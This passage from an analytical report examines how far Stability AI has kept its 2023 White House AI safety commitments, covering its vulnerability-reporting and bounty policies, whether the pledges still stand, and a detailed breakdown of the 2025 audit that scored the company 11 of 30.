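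*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. About 40 percent ran a bounty, which pays for valid reports, 16 percent had a disclosure policy that set rules but paid nothing, and 21 companies had only a contact address. Another 36 percent had nothing, though the figure was 8 percent among companies that supply generative models. Judging by its safety page, Stability AI offers only a contact address.

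An address for reporting misuse is meant for cases such as someone trying to generate abusive pictures on the company's platform. A bounty rewards researchers for finding the model vulnerabilities that make such misuse possible, which they may do before anyone has exploited them. That can take days of work, and the email address offers no reward for it. A proper bounty programme also specifies what researchers may test and often promises not to take legal action against them. Stability AI's safety page warns that the company may suspend accounts for policy violations, so a researcher who probes its filters without permission could lose access.

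A report about model behaviour can help a company correct its next model and warn the people using the current one, though there are reasonable objections to paying for such reports. OpenAI has argued that problems with model behaviour are not standalone flaws that a company can fix directly, according to Piao and colleagues, and only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them as eligible. Such problems are even harder to fix in open weights that people have already downloaded. Google nevertheless announced a bounty specific to generative AI in October 2023, within months of signing its own commitments.

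The company's position in 2026 is therefore better than Jones found it in February 2024, but still appears to fall short of pledge 4. It might now do well on his test if someone answers the emails, but there is no public sign of a reward. The company could run a private bounty, as ten of the companies in the study by Piao and colleagues did, but only researchers it had invited could take part.

### Whether the pledge still stands

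Under Akkaraju, Stability AI has not publicly withdrawn from the White House commitments, but it seems to have stopped talking about them. It does not mention them in the announcement of his appointment, the child-safety principles, the transparency report, the safety page or the August 2026 funding announcement. The omission is most significant in the transparency report, which describes work that would count toward at least four of the eight pledges. The only partnerships that report lists concern child safety. The new managers may regard the 2023 promises as Mostaque's or as obsolete, or may have had no reason to bring them up.

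President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The companies' commitments predated the order and did not depend on it, so the revocation did not cancel them. But it removed much of the political pressure to honour them, because the administration that had collected them was gone and its successor had rejected its main AI policy.

The commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The most plausible candidate is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It requires AI-generated images, audio and video to be marked in a machine-readable way. This overlaps heavily with the provenance pledge, so a company could argue that the Act has replaced that pledge. The Act's requirements for adversarial testing and incident reporting apply to the most powerful general-purpose models, a group that probably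 excludes Stability AI's image and music generators. The Act does not require anyone to reward people who report flaws, so the promise to do that probably still stands.

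## How the 2025 audit scored Stability AI, and what the score can show

Eight of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments published some account of how they were carrying them out, but Stability AI did not. The fullest assessment of its record is therefore the audit by Wang and colleagues, who gave it 11 points out of 30. Only Apple, which signed ten months after Stability AI, scored lower. Several signatories that had no crisis scored about the same as Stability AI, so the company's crisis may not explain its poor result.

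### How the audit worked

The audit's 30 indicators are excerpts from the commitments, worth one point each. Wang and colleagues began with documents the companies published, such as model cards, technical papers, press releases and usage policies. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find what each company had done on each indicator since the beginning of 2023. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model. For Stability AI this was Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator released in October 2024, four months after Akkaraju took over.

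Two of the four authors independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and all four authors settled the rest by discussion. They call this substantial agreement, but two scorers would have agreed about half the time by chance, because just over half of the final scores were ones. If Stability AI was typical, the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven of its 30 indicators, so a gap of one or two points between companies means very little.

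A zero means that the auditors found insufficient public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only pledge 6, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done. Stability AI could have guarded its unreleased weights carefully and still scored zero if it never described how. A zero for bounties is stronger evidence of inaction, because a bounty has to be public to attract many people.

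### Stability AI's scores

| Commitment | Stability AI's points | As a percentage | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 1 of 3 | 33% | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 2 of 4 | 50% | 53% |
| 3. Security of weights | 0 of 3 | 0% | 23% |
| 4. Vulnerability reporting | 0 of 2 | 0% | 34% |
| 5. Provenance | 3 of 4 | 75% | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 4 of 7 | 57% | 64% |
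| 7. Research on societal risks | 1 of 4 | 25% | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |
| Total | 11 of 30 | 36.7% | 53.3% |

The total counts every indicator equally, so public reporting has more than three times the weight of vulnerability reporting. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, Stability AI's score falls to 30 percent and the average for all companies to 49 percent.

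On information sharing, Stability AI received one point for joining the NIST consortium, as did every other company. The second point was for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and Stability AI received it based on its promises about sharing information on CSAM. Only seven companies got this point, and the other six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading developers share safety information.

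That second point was generous. The criterion called for a forum that restricts who can join and controls what members do with sensitive information, and a promise to share information doesn't show that a company has shared any. Inflection also worked with Thorn, the nonprofit behind the child-safety pledge, but did not receive the point. Stability AI's membership of the Internet Watch Foundation would have been better evidence.

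Stability AI scored zero for sharing information with other companies and zero for sharing it with governments. Wang and colleagues considered its commercial partnerships, such as the one that brought its image models to Amazon's Bedrock service, but did not count them because their main purpose was not safety. They also did not count its participation in the Senate AI Insight Forum, because the company had not initiated the contact and the contact was not ongoing. To score on government sharing, a company needed a sustained exchange of non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

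This standard follows the title of pledge 2, which is more ambitious than the text below it. Stability AI probably satisfied the text, and its half marks are a fair measure of how far it went toward the aim in the title.

The audit has two indicators for vulnerability reporting, one for a new bounty and another for adding AI systems to an existing one. The pledge requires only one of these, so a company could keep its promise and still score one out of two, as Adobe and Google did. Stability AI scored zero on both, and the explanation for each is "No relevant evidence found."

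A point for this commitment was fairly easy to earn. Anthropic earned one for a bounty open only to invited researchers, and Inflection earned one for a closed pilot. Stability AI could have earned one for a private programme if it had described the programme publicly.

Nvidia got full marks in Jones's test of February 2024 but zero on pledge 4 in the 2025 audit. Both results are possible because a company can answer reports promptly without paying for them. Stability AI did badly on both tests, so its failure on pledge 4 is the best-supported finding about any of its eight commitments.

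### Scores that could have gone the other way

The three zeros for weight security are the least informative part of the result, because the researchers scored Stability AI on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose weights were already public. In the revised version of the audit, they gave Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. The same treatment would raise Stability AI to 14 points. That would be too generous, since the company still had to protect each model until its release, but it shows how much the score depends on whether a pledge applies to a company.

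The audit was more lenient on provenance. It awarded two points based on a single 2023 announcement about adding Content Credentials to the company's API, one for marking images and one for giving people a way to tell whether an image came from the company's tools. It deducted nothing for the metadata being easy to strip or absent from the openly released models.

Stability AI received a point for the red-teaming event at DEF CON, although it took place before the company signed the commitments. It received no point for internal red-teaming because the Stable Diffusion 3.5 model card mentions red-teaming but does not specify whether the company's own staff or outsiders did it. The company may well have done this testing and described it too vaguely.

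Stability AI's first transparency report, which it had published by October 2025, also came too late to count. The report gives results of tests for CSAM, which would probably have earned the company points for reporting adversarial testing results and for reporting safety evaluations, a criterion that explicitly covers child safety. It also describes Content Credentials on some audio, which might have earned the missing provenance point. Together, these points would bring the total to 14.

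The same report describes the British police unit's work on Stable Diffusion 3. This work is closer to sharing information with a government than any Senate appearance, but a single exercise would probably not have met the audit's requirement for a sustained arrangement. Other companies also published new material after the cut-off, so Stability AI's extra points alone don't show whether its rank would have improved.

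### When Stability AI earned its points

Wang and colleagues cite a document for each point. In most cases its date shows who was running the company at the time.

| Indicator | Evidence | Period |
|---|---|---|
| External red-teaming | DEF CON event, August 2023 | Before the resignation |
| Forum for shared standards | NIST consortium, February 2024 | Before the resignation |
| Provenance for images | Content Credentials announcement, 2023 | Before the resignation |
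| Tool to recognise the company's own images | Same announcement | Before the resignation |
| Reporting capabilities | Technical paper on Stable Diffusion 3, March 2024 | Before the resignation |
| Work on provenance standards | Submission to NIST, 2024 | Probably before the resignation |
| Forum that shares information on risks | Child-safety pledge, April 2024 | Interim period |
| Protecting children | Same pledge | Interim period |
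| Reporting limitations | Stable Diffusion 3.5 model card, October 2024 | New management |
| Reporting appropriate uses | Same model card | New management |
| Reporting inappropriate uses | Acceptable use policy, 2024 | Unclear |

The study gives only the year for the submission to NIST and the acceptable use policy, so it is hard to tell whether they came before or after Mostaque left. Brooks had described the company's provenance metadata by November 2023, so that work began under Mostaque even if the submission came later. The paper on Stable Diffusion 3 appeared shortly before Mostaque resigned. Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz, the three researchers who left that month, helped write it.

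About six of the 11 points therefore come from Mostaque's time, two from the interim period, and two or three from the new management. The search covered almost 15 months under Mostaque, three under the interim chief executives and six under Akkaraju. Stability AI therefore earned roughly one point every two and a half months before the resignation, one every month and a half in the interim period, and one every two or three months under Akkaraju. These numbers are small, and several points share a document, but they do not suggest that the company's safety work stopped when its founder left.

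The dates also don't reliably show when a practice began, because the audit needed only one document per indicator and used the latest flagship for model reporting. Stability AI had published model cards before, so the two points from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 card may reflect an earlier practice. The three points it missed on public reporting, for safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing, are easier to attribute to the new management, which was responsible for deciding whether to publish test results with the model. The model was released under Akkaraju, when the company had new money and far less debt.

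### Whether the upheaval explains the low score

Stability AI did slightly worse than the other companies that signed on the same day. If the crisis had badly damaged its compliance, it should have done clearly worse. The table shows each September signatory's revised score in points.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Without the four provenance indicators |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 16 | 12 |
| Nvidia | 15 | 11 |
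| Salesforce | 15 | 11 |
| Palantir | 14 | 10 |
| Cohere | 13 | 9 |
| Scale AI | 12 | 8 |
| Stability AI | 11 | 8 |
| Adobe | 11 | 7 |

The second column of scores excludes provenance because companies whose flagship models produce no images or sound received all four provenance points automatically. Six of the eight September signatories benefited from this. Stability AI's models do produce images and sound, so it had to earn its points and lost one for audio. Without provenance, it scored 8 out of 26, and the group averaged 9.5. The two scorers disagreed too often for that difference to need an explanation. Excluding provenance is unfair to Adobe, which earned its four points with its own image tools, but Adobe and Stability AI have the same full score.

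Wang and colleagues first posted the study in August 2025 and changed some of these totals in a September revision, but Stability AI's scores stayed the same. In the August version, Palantir and Scale AI also had 11 points, or 7 without provenance, and Salesforce had 14. The revision gave Palantir its three default points for weight security. Scale AI has 12 points in the revised summary of scores but still 11 in the detailed list of reasons, and the text still gives both Palantir and Scale AI 36.7 percent.

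As a result, the September signatories average 42.5 percent on the August scores and 44.6 percent on the revised ones. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues also give two averages for all 16 companies, 54 percent in the abstract and 53.3 percent in the text. Stability AI is a little below its group's average in every version.

Adobe is the most useful comparison because it also makes image generators and received the same total score, despite being large and profitable and having no comparable crisis. Stability AI's crisis may therefore not fully explain its score. Finances also don't seem to explain the scores on vulnerability reporting, where Adobe was the only September signatory to score above zero. IBM and Nvidia both scored zero, though they could have afforded a bounty far more easily than Stability AI.

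Most of Stability AI's other zeros were also common. In the revised scores, Stability AI had a zero on 19 indicators, and on 15 of them at least four of the other seven September signatories did too. The four exceptions were provenance for audio, safety research, privacy, and research on problems such as climate change and cancer. The audio zero means little, because most of the group got that point automatically. The crisis may well have affected the other three, since a company that cannot pay its cloud bills is unlikely to fund climate research. Even if Stability AI would otherwise have earned all three points, its total would have been 14, close to the group's average.

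Inflection, like Stability, scored 11 points, and it also went through an upheaval. Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, the month Mostaque resigned. The other six July signatories scored between 20 and 25. This is weak evidence that upheaval lowers scores, because Adobe also scored 11 without any. The six higher-scoring companies were all much larger or better funded, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, membership in which itself earned points for information sharing. Much of the evidence for Inflection's score also dates from 2023, before its staff left.

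The audit covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether Stability AI would have scored higher in 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) offers a partial baseline. It rated ten developers in October 2023, five months before Mostaque resigned, and judged Stability AI on Stable Diffusion 2. Bommasani and Klyman co-wrote the audit and also worked on the index, so the index is not a wholly independent check.

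Stability AI got full marks in the 2023 index for disclosing its methods and giving access to its model. It met only 14 percent of the indicators on risks, against an average of 24 percent for the ten developers, and none of those on mitigations (the measures a developer takes to reduce risks), where the average was 26 percent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Stability AI among the companies that did relatively well in 2023, often because they were more open about the resources used to build their models. So while Mostaque was in charge, the company was already open about how it built its models but disclosed little about their risks. The 2025 audit found much the same imbalance in the company's public reporting at the end of 2024.
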